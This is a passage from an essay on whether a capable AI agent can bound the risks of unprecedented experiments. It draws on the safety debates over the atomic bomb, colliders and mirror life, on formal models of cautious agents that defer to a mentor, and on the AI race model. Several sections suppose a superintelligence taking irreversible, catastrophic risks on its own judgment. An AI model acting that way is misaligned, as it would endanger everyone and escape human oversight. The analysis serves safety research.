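A cleverer agent with only the bank's records is in the same position as the bank. It might do better by using other evidence, such as other countries' lending rules or what borrowers say about their budgets, and a superintelligence would surely find much more of this evidence than a bank. The proof limits what an agent can learn from a particular set of data, but leaves open how much it can learn altogether.

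Some people also study the agent and adapt to it. Fraudsters change their methods in response to the system that detects them. Fybish and Susnjak suggest that patients who know that "high-risk" cases get extra care might exaggerate their symptoms. These people are harder to predict than drivers who dislike crowds, because they try to anticipate the agent's actions and have a reason to make its forecasts fail.

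Defensive forecasting gives a partial answer. Its guarantee holds even against a hostile opponent, but it only covers averages. If an agent makes 10,000 forecasts and badly misjudges one, such as whether a rival will start a war, the average moves by at most 0.0001.

### The first time

Each of these results assumes something about how the world responds.

| Result | How people may respond | What the forecaster needs |
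|---|---|---|
| Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, 1954 | Continuously | Knowledge of the response, in order to find the right forecast |
| Perdomo and colleagues, 2020 | Gradually, and in the same way each time the same model is in use | Repeated rounds of retraining |
| Perdomo, 2025 | Abruptly or not, but with the same odds whenever the same kind of person gets the same forecast | Many rounds, and forecasts chosen partly at random |

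The 2025 theorem also assumes that outcomes lie within a fixed range and that forecasts change what happens to people without changing the facts the forecaster has about them. Patients who exaggerate their symptoms violate the second assumption. The 2020 theory allows for such patients, but only if they react gradually.

A first-time intervention meets few of these conditions. Suppose an agent plans to introduce a currency that no government controls, or a drug that doubles the human lifespan. The response might well be continuous, in which case some correct forecast exists, but the agent has no record of earlier rounds from which to find it. The agent also cannot count on the same response a second time, because people's experience of the first currency or drug could change how they respond to the next.

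The bound on average error in Perdomo's paper is useful only after many rounds. For a single test at 95% confidence, it is roughly 7.9/√n after n rounds, so guaranteeing an average error below 0.1 takes about 6,300 rounds. Before about the 63rd round, the bound is above 1, which every forecast between 0 and 1 satisfies, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the first round. Forecasters often do better than such bounds.

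What an agent already knows about people may still be enough to predict the effects of some interventions. Economists can predict that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce sales in a country that has never had one, because people have responded to higher prices many times before. Such predictions become doubtful when the intervention changes what people want, whom they trust, or how they decide.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise forecasters to use their models for small changes near what they have already tried, and to explore gradually. An agent that can follow this advice replaces one large change with a series of rounds, so the theorems start to apply. For example, a new currency can begin in one town. But a town that uses a currency alone behaves differently from a country where everyone uses it, just as the traffic forecasts behaved differently with half the drivers than with all of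 them. Even a long and successful trial might therefore end just before the reaction becomes too strong.

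## Can the risk of an untried experiment be bounded without predicting its details?

An agent may not need to predict what an experiment will do if it can show that the worst possible result is tolerable, or that a terrible result is extremely unlikely. Someone who lends a stranger £100 can't lose more than that, even though they can't predict whether the stranger will repay it. If arguments like this work for dangerous experiments, a capable agent could act safely in many situations whose outcomes it can't predict, which would strongly support the competence view. Four such arguments are common.

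| Argument | Why the experiment should be safe | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural precedent | Nature has run the same experiment many times without disaster | The natural version matches in every way that matters, and we could see the traces of a disaster |
| Energy or resource budget | The process can't get enough energy or material to do great harm | The budget includes every source |
| Small steps | Trouble will show up on a small scale first | Harm grows gradually, and people notice it before the next step |
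| Containment | Whatever happens will stay inside | The barrier holds against everything the experiment can produce |

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 American physicists planning the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist on the project, examined the idea and found it "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Edward Teller, whose calculations had caused the worry, then studied the question more fully with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Their 1946 Los Alamos report stayed classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

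Without trying to predict the explosion in detail, the three physicists compared the rate at which fusion heats the air with the rate at which electrons in very hot air radiate energy away. A fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where they didn't know a number, they assumed a dangerous value, for instance that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their one worry, that the ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, to only about 1.6.

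A second calculation, of the energy required, made up for this thin margin. The ratio gets that low only at around 100 billion degrees. To heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, a bomb would have to completely fission more than a thousand tonnes of material, and the Nagasaki bomb fissioned about one kilogram. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes another reason for confidence: in such a large volume, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light.

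The report still mentioned a distant possibility of the air burning in some more complicated way and recommended further work, but it gave no probability of disaster. Yet Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent tried to find out where this number came from, and in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) he reports Bethe's view that Compton made it up and that it was far too high. An energy budget can show that a disaster is impossible if its assumptions are true, but it doesn't show how likely they are to be false.

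The designers of a later American bomb left the contribution of one kind of lithium in the fuel out of their budget. When the bomb was tested in 1954, as Castle Bravo, it released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008, *Probing the Improbable*). A two- to fourfold error would have wiped out the margin of 1.6 in the Los Alamos report, but it would have made little difference to the second budget, where the gap was about a millionfold.

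### Steps and barriers

Small steps work best when there is a clear warning before the danger point. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. If each neutron leads to k new ones on average, a single neutron starts a chain of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k) neutrons.

Each starting neutron leads to a total of 2 neutrons when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, and the total grows without limit once k reaches 1. The neutron counts therefore rose steeply as the pile grew, and the team could calculate in advance which layer would start a lasting chain reaction.

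An experiment can be close in scale to earlier ones and still involve untested conditions. Fermi's team changed only the size of the pile, but Castle Bravo used a different fuel from the hydrogen bomb of about ten megatons that the United States had exploded in 1952. The success of that earlier test therefore could not show how the lithium in Bravo's fuel would behave.

The advantage of containment is that nobody needs to understand what is inside. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million times. But the failures are not independent if a single event can break both barriers. At a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention laboratory of the highest safety level, lightning, combined with construction damage to a cable, shut down the air-pressure system that stops dangerous germs from escaping (Johnson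 2016, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*).

### Cosmic rays and colliders

Particle colliders have had the most thorough safety debate of this kind. A collider accelerates two beams of particles almost to the speed of light and makes them crash into each other. Physicists have considered three remote ways in which this could destroy the Earth:

- A collision might make a tiny black hole that swallows the planet.
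- It might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.
- It might trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space to a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees addressed the worry that particle colliders could trigger vacuum decay by looking at collisions in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with one another and with stars and planets for billions of years. Hut and Rees showed that foreseeable colliders were much less likely to trigger vacuum decay than all the natural collisions that could already have affected us. Since we are still here, the risk from colliders should be tiny.

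The arithmetic is simple. Suppose every collision has the same chance p of causing a disaster. The chance that N collisions cause none is about e^(−pN), which is 5% when pN is 3. So after N harmless natural collisions we can be 95% confident that p is below 3/N, and an experiment with n collisions has a risk of at most

3 × n / N.

If nature has run a billion times as many collisions as the collider will, without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the collider's risk of causing one is three in a billion. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing what happens inside a collision, but the natural collisions must match the artificial ones in every way that affects the chance of a catastrophe.

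Cosmic-ray collisions are energetic enough for the argument. Giddings and Mangano point out in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (2008) that some cosmic rays hit the Earth with a collision energy of more than 100 trillion electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the world's most powerful collider, was designed for 14 trillion.

Cosmic-ray and collider collisions differ, however, in how fast their products move. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever they produce keeps moving forward at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the product can be slow. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might therefore fly through the Earth and out into space, while one made in a collider might stay inside the Earth and grow. If so, the Earth's survival of cosmic rays would be no evidence that the collider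 is safe.

Giddings and Mangano closed this gap. They first explain that theory predicts such black holes would evaporate in something like 10⁻²⁷ seconds. If the black holes somehow lasted, most would carry an electric charge, and a charged black hole from a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth, so the original argument would apply. The only remaining danger is a black hole that both lasts and is neutral, which no known theory predicts.

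They then assume it happens anyway. A neutral black hole could fly through the Earth, but it would get stuck in a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are the extremely dense remains of dead stars. A typical white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into the size of the Earth. If such black holes were dangerous, the ones that cosmic rays make would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

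The result depends on how gravity behaves at short distances. Colliders could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions, which would make gravity much stronger below some crossover distance. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star, and found:

| Crossover distance | What follows |
|---|---|
| Below about 20 nanometres | A black hole would need longer than the Sun's lifetime to damage the Earth |
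| Above about 1.5 nanometres | Black holes would have destroyed dense stars that we can still see |

The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one of them. This is about as strong as a natural-precedent argument can be, though it required a great deal of physics about how black holes stop and grow. The argument relies on better-tested predictions in place of a prediction of the experiment.

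### What the strangelet bounds allowed

The arguments about strangelets were weaker. In 2000 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, started up at Brookhaven in New York State to smash gold nuclei together. One group of physicists argued that it was safe because cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, set out to find ways in which this comparison could fail:

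- **Material.** RHIC collides gold with gold, but gold is rare both in cosmic rays and on the Moon. The strongest lunar limits treat collisions between iron nuclei as equivalent. If only nuclei as heavy as gold can make strangelets, the Moon gives no useful limit.
- **Speed.** A strangelet made on the Moon would move fast and might break up as it slowed down. One made at RHIC could be slow enough to survive.
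- **Lifetime.** A second group avoided the problem of speed by considering collisions in open space. Strangelets made there would slow down, drift into newly forming stars and make them explode, so the number of exploding stars limits how many there can be. But a strangelet that lasted only a few years would decay before it reached a star, and it could still destroy the Earth if somebody made it here.

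Kent did not think any of these was likely. He argued that data alone never set an upper limit on the risk, because someone has to assume the natural case is similar enough to the experiment. Anyone who claims the risk is below one in a hundred million has to be about that sure of the assumption.

His other criticism applies even if all the assumptions are right. The second group calculated that the risk over RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, and concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But that is 50 million periods of ten years, so the limit for the whole time is

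50,000,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 1,

which is no limit at all. If the true risk were equal to the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth during those 500 million years would be 63%. The physicists had shown only that a disaster was unlikely early on. The first group had made a similar mistake. The first version of their report described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", though they later removed the phrase.

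Kent suggests multiplying each limit by the number of people who would die. A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a population of six billion comes to 120 expected deaths, and he doubts that any government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. He also compares the risk with British rules for nuclear waste, which limit the risk of killing a handful of people to one in a million per year. By that standard, the yearly risk of killing everyone would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵. The leader of a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN called multiplying the risk by the number of deaths "absurd".

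I think Kent is right about what the bounds prove, but the figure of 120 is easy to misread. It shows only that the bound is too weak to justify the experiment without theoretical arguments. It is not an estimate of how many people RHIC would kill, because the true risk may be zero, and Kent says it is exactly zero if current theory is correct. The first group had always thought the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own.

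Physicists made these judgements about an experiment their own field wanted. Johnson notes that American regulators often act against a private company over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, while government agencies decide whether their own experiments are safe enough. An AI system that calculated the risks of its own plans would be in the same position as those agencies.

### When the safety argument is wrong

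A report that puts the risk at one in a billion is really giving the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord and colleagues write the total as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. The vertical bar means "if". Suppose the risk is 10⁻⁹ if the argument is sound, the chance of a flaw is 10⁻³, and the risk if there is a flaw is also 10⁻³. Then

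P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report's argument is wrong, so lowering that figure further would barely reduce the total risk.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. The argument about strangelets in space had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

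"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes failures in an argument's calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, since the designers knew the right theory but left out something important. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. A more capable agent should make far fewer calculation errors, and it could check its models against many alternatives. Greater capability helps least with failures like Kelvin's, for the same reason that reasoning can't always replace experiment.

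A second argument can lower the risk a lot if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, this brings the total down from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If both rely partly on the same physics, so that the second is flawed one time in ten when the first is flawed, the total is about 10⁻⁷. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments in this way, but still thought in 2008 that the case for the Large Hadron Collider needed more work.

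The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument is flawed. A mistake in a safety report does not by itself make an experiment dangerous. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, strange matter has to be stable, small lumps of it have to carry a negative charge, the collider has to make one, the lump has to survive slowing down, and then it has to start a runaway reaction. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the risk with a flawed argument would be 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻³, and the total would fall to about 10⁻⁸. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody knows the risk if the argument is flawed, but they argue that anyone who uses a very low value must justify it, which seems fair when the stakes are this high.

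Some critics think the formula would make even dropping a pencil count as a risk to the world, because nobody can be completely certain that it's safe. Ord and colleagues reply that with no known way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The formula matters only when someone can describe how the disaster might happen.

### What survivors can infer

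Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a flaw in the argument from cosmic rays in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* We could not have observed the Earth's destruction. Even if most planets like ours were destroyed early, everyone able to think about the question would live on one of the survivors. The Earth's long survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

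*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show the size of this effect. In a version with invented numbers, 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of suffering a catastrophe that kills everyone 99% of the time. Five hundred planets escape it and another five survive it, so only five of the 505 planets that still have inhabitants show any trace of it. Inhabitants who estimated the risk from these traces would put it at 1%, when it was really 50%. If the catastrophe killed everyone only 10% of the time, they would get 47%, close to the true figure. The more likely a catastrophe is to kill everyone, the more the past record understates its risk.

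One way around the problem is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom note that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and that many very old stars exist. The white dwarfs in the black hole argument are also good evidence, because we would still be here if a distant one had vanished.

This doesn't work for vacuum decay. The collapse would travel so fast that it would kill us as soon as we could see it, so we could never observe a region it had destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a collapse reached them. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated that such a late formation would be very unlikely if these disasters happened more often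 than about once in a billion years. They combined this limit with the Brookhaven report's estimate that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as colliders to cause a disaster, and got a yearly risk from colliders of at most 10⁻¹².

Kent thought this repair was itself mistaken. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he explained that most disasters can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If they happen at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to last 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. He also objected to the factor of 1,000, because the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report support only a factor of 10.

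The first objection seems right for asteroids and strangelets. It seems weaker for vacuum decay, which would destroy a cloud of gas as thoroughly as the planet that might later form from it. Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument for vacuum decay. Still, experts found a flaw in an important safety argument, and another expert then found a flaw in the correction, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of error seems optimistic for arguments of this kind.

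### States that nature has never made

Tegmark and Bostrom warned that their limit does not cover disasters that only technology can cause, and vacuum decay might be one of them.

Particles get their mass from the Higgs field, which fills all of space. Current measurements suggest that the field could fall to a state of much lower energy if something pushed it over a barrier. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that triggering this fall, called vacuum decay, would take about 1,000 Higgs particles packed into a tiny region. Two colliding particles produce such a cluster with a probability of roughly e^(−1000), whatever their energy. Even on generous assumptions, fewer than e^160 cosmic-ray collisions have reached the necessary energy. So cosmic rays could not have triggered vacuum decay, and neither could a collider that also relies on two-particle collisions.

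This is reassuring about today's colliders, but it also means cosmic rays have never tested the dangerous state. Strumia estimates that no collision has ever brought around 1,000 cosmic rays together at one point with enough energy. The early universe was hot enough, but it isn't a good precedent either, because the heat would have helped hold the Higgs field in place.

Strumia then asks whether technology could do what nature has not. He imagines several electron beams meeting at one point, each electron with millions of times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider. He calls these ideas futuristic and unrealistic, and his simulation makes many approximations, but the exercise is a useful test of the other three arguments.

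An energy budget would not be reassuring, because it limits only the energy the experimenters put in, and nearly all the destructive energy would come from empty space. The smallest push that could start the collapse has an energy of about 500 joules, enough to lift a 10-kilogram suitcase five metres. The beams would need more, but only about as much as the battery of a small electric car holds. The difficulty is concentrating that energy.

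Raising the beam strength in small steps might not help either. In the simulation, beams with a strength of 90 (in Strumia's units) disturbed the Higgs field, which then settled into a harmless pulsation. Beams with a strength of 100 started a collapse that spread at the speed of light. A team that raised the strength by ten at a time would see no smaller disaster before the collapse. It might see the pulsation and stop, but only if it already knew what the pulsation meant.

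Strumia speculates that intense beams of particles could contain the bubble by pressing on it from all sides, even though no signal can outrun the collapse. But Strumia also says that nobody has established that such control is possible, and that it would have to work dangerously fast.

Physicists disagree sharply about whether any technology could make our vacuum collapse to a lower-energy state. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 of them how likely it was that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the collapse. The question assumed that our vacuum is metastable, meaning that such a state exists. Eleven answered 0% and five answered 90% or more.

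Several of the eleven argued from natural precedent that if anything could trigger the collapse, it would already have done so somewhere in the universe's long and violent history. Others thought the energy needed was too high. The five replied, in effect, that a determined enough civilisation can do anything the laws of physics allow.

The survey is small, and 85 of the 105 experts whom Stone and colleagues identified didn't answer. Some declined because they feared the press would use the results to attack present experiments, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents to give low numbers. I would not read much into the proportions. The respondents' reasons are more informative. Strumia's calculation counts against the argument from the universe's history because it describes a state that nature seems never to have made, though it doesn't show that anyone could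 make it. But a flat 0% is hard to defend, since it leaves no room for a flaw in the argument.

The people who might one day do such an experiment would have a much better theory than ours, and perhaps that theory would show whether the experiment was safe. Until then, a superintelligence that wanted to use extreme physics could not rely on the cosmic-ray argument just because it had worked for every collider so far. The more inventive its experiments were, the less likely it would be that similar events had already occurred in nature.

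### Mirror life

If biologists made a mirror bacterium, the experiment would have no natural precedent. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids, the parts of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of all these molecules.

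Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) estimates that nobody will be able to for at least a decade. It also explains that evolution has never produced one because evolution works through small changes, and no series of small changes could reverse all of a cell's molecules together. So the absence of any past harm from mirror bacteria is no evidence that they are safe.

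Scientists can predict some of the behaviour of mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Chemistry works almost identically for both forms, so a mirror bacterium in a mirror world would behave just like an ordinary one in ours. How it would fare in our world is uncertain. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria both recognise them largely by the shapes of their molecules. The World Health Organization (WHO) warns that mirror bacteria might escape both, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species.

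The three remaining arguments do little to bound the risk from mirror bacteria. A resource budget is weak because bacteria multiply. One cell that divides once a day has about a trillion descendants after 40 days, so the amount that escapes hardly matters. A shortage of suitable food might stop them, but they might be able to live on nutrients such as acetate, which have no left- or right-handed form.

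Researchers can work toward a mirror cell in small steps, but the dangerous property, the ability to reproduce, appears only at the last one. Chemists already make mirror proteins and mirror DNA, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. These molecules can't reproduce, so WHO does not consider them a major concern, but for the same reason researchers can learn little from them about how a living mirror cell would spread. Some scientists would therefore stop earlier, before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds its proteins.

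Containment depends on how many laboratories use the technology. If each laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak per year, a single one will probably run for decades without a leak, but 50 laboratories working for 20 years would have a 63% chance of at least one. Biologists could also design mirror bacteria to die outside the laboratory, but the 38 scientists who warned about mirror life in *Science* in 2024 thought that nobody should create even those without compelling evidence that mirror life isn't extraordinarily dangerous.

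Their argument might also be flawed. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that one scientist, Dr Perrin, thought the discussion had said too little about how the immune system could respond and how many existing drugs might work. WHO is less hopeful about drugs, because most antibiotics fit only the ordinary form of their targets. It adds that even if doctors could treat people, nobody could treat every threatened species.

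Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers the estimated risk if the argument predicts disaster and raises it if the argument predicts safety. But the two cases lead to different decisions. Even if the argument that mirror life is dangerous had only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the risk would be enormous compared with those in the collider debate. WHO also sees few benefits that would require a living mirror cell, since chemists can probably make enough of the useful molecules without one.

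The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that signatories of a statement at a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology said nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Immunologists could do some of that research now by testing how immune cells react to mirror molecules, which cannot multiply if they escape.

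## Would a capable agent stay within what it can predict?

The call not to make mirror life protects people only if everyone who could make it refrains. The competence view also needs such restraint. An agent with good foresight and calibration knows roughly how large a risk is, but whether it takes the risk depends on what it wants and on what others might do in the meantime.

### Waiting to find out

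Suppose an agent with long-term goals expects some benefit every year for the next billion years. It would lose nearly all of that benefit in a catastrophe now, but would give up only one ten-millionth of it by waiting a century. It should therefore wait if doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in ten million.

Waiting also gives an agent time to learn before it does something it can't undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced a measure of what this is worth, called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restated the idea in a two-period model.

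Suppose a dam would earn 10 in the first period. In the second it would earn 100 with a probability of 60%, or lose 80 with a probability of 40% because the flooded valley turns out to have been valuable. Nobody can remove the dam once it is there. The expected results are:

- build now: 10 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 38
- wait, learn nothing, and build anyway: 28
- wait, find out which case is true, and build only if it is the good one: 0.6 × 100 = 60

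A planner who forgets about learning compares 38 with 28 and builds at once, while one who expects to learn compares 38 with 60 and waits. The quasi-option value is 60 − 28 = 32, the expected loss that the second planner avoids. If the dam earned more than 32 in the first period, building now would be right even though it is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher did not argue that people should avoid every irreversible step.

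The argument assumes that people will gain the knowledge whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and think it fits most environmental decisions, since biologists can look for medicinal plants in a valley without flooding it. But an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. If people can learn only by acting, the case for at least some action gets stronger. How much action is justified depends on whether one exploratory well is enough to settle the question.

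Untested conditions are often more like the oil field. There may be some indirect evidence, such as how immune cells react to mirror molecules, and a capable agent would probably learn more from it than people could. But an agent that wants to know how a whole country will react to a new currency may learn little by waiting, in which case delay has drawbacks and almost no benefit.

### Agents that ask first

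AI researchers have tried to design agents that are inherently cautious. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers many world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. At each step, it selects the models it considers most probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 99%. It then chooses the plan whose worst expected result across those models is best.

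The agent also has a mentor, perhaps a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent picks one world-model and one guess about the mentor's habits at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks they are. It asks if these picks imply that the mentor would beat the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. It also asks the mentor whenever every plan open to it has a worst case of zero.

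Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of any given kind, even if its designers couldn't have described the event. In the proof, for any event that has never happened, such as the release of a machine that copies itself, there is a world-model that agrees with the truth until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can refute this model until the event happens. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the model, so every plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero.

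The amount of pessimism this takes can be extreme. Cohen and Hutter's limit is

chance that the agent breaks the precedent ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability the agent gave the true world-model at the start, and c is how probable the doom-predicting version was in comparison. If w is 1/10 and c is 1/1,000, a β of 99% guarantees nothing at all. To keep the chance below 1%, β has to be 99.9999%.

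The theorems also need strong assumptions. The agent's models must include the true world, its guesses about the mentor must include the mentor's real behaviour, and the rewards it actually receives must always stay above zero. The agent could meet the first condition by considering every world-model that a computer could run, but no real computer could do that calculation. Even under these assumptions, the agent avoids catastrophe only if the mentor does.

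This kind of caution also has a drawback, because the theorem applies to unprecedented cures as well as unprecedented disasters. The agent leaves most new kinds of action to its mentor, though it can still improve on the mentor with familiar ones. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of ½, and the agent learns to favour the better one.

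An agent that asks too rarely is in trouble. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking its mentor at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. They found a way out for agents that can transfer knowledge between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar case, then

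loss of safety ≤ L × distance between the two situations

for some fixed number L. If the mentor's behaviour is also simple enough to learn, the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's own, while its questions become rarer. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor.

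Both conditions look doubtful for a superintelligence in untested circumstances. A human mentor would be guessing too, and similar situations can have very different outcomes. In Strumia's simulation, a slightly stronger beam caused empty space to collapse instead of pulsating harmlessly. The earlier results show that engineers could in principle build restraint into an agent. They give no reason to think that an agent acquires restraint by becoming more capable, since somebody has to choose β.

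### Reasons to go anyway

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the opposite pressure with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions and can't tell which leads to high reward forever and which leads to low reward forever. If it never tries anything new, it avoids the bad action but also gives up the good one. This caution could sacrifice a great deal of reward if the largest gains lie only in untested conditions.

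But an agent that refuses to miss any possible gain fares badly. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable world. To guarantee this, an agent has to keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues proved that any given event will then either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too restricted to destroy itself.

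The proof assumes that the agent never finds a way to get almost perfect rewards forever, since it could then stop exploring. The guarantee is also less attractive than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its present position. An agent stuck in a trap therefore counts as optimal if it makes the best of the trap. A sensible agent would probably give up the guarantee and leave some possibilities untried.

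The agent may also have short-term goals. Cohen and colleagues define an agent's effective horizon as the time after which it barely cares what happens. If an agent discounts the future by 10% a year, 99% of its concern falls within the next 44 years. In the dam example, a planner who values the second period at less than 31% of the first builds immediately, because a profit of 10 now is worth more to the planner than the chance to avoid a later loss.

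Even a patient agent might accept some danger. One forum writer compares a well-meaning superintelligence to a skier, who doesn't want to hit a tree but makes it more likely by going skiing. The writer approves of skiing, and would probably approve of the AI's choices after thinking them over, but still finds it strange that such an AI could wipe out humanity by accident. The skier knows the odds, so even a fatal accident would be foreseeable. A skier who leaves the marked runs for a slope nobody has skied, and so can't know the odds, better illustrates the relocation view.

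The comparison fails over long periods. A day's skiing kills very roughly one skier in a million, which is a reasonable risk for someone who skis for a few hundred days. An agent that took a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything each day would have a 31% chance of losing it within 1,000 years. An agent with plans for a billion years would have to be far more careful than any skier. The agent might also be risking everyone's lives, while skiers mostly risk their own.

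### Rivals

An agent that would prefer to wait may go ahead because somebody else won't wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

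Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a win from an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

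s = μ / (en)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

With μ = 1 and the highest enmity in the model, e = 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. Two teams with an enmity of ½ take full precautions, which reduces the chance to zero. Every team knows exactly how dangerous its choice is, so better foresight would not help any of them.

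More knowledge can even make disaster more likely. For two teams with full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% if they know no one's capabilities and 67% if they know their own or everyone's. Teams without this knowledge all choose the same middling level of safety, but a team that knows it has a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Highly capable agents would presumably be good at judging one another's abilities.

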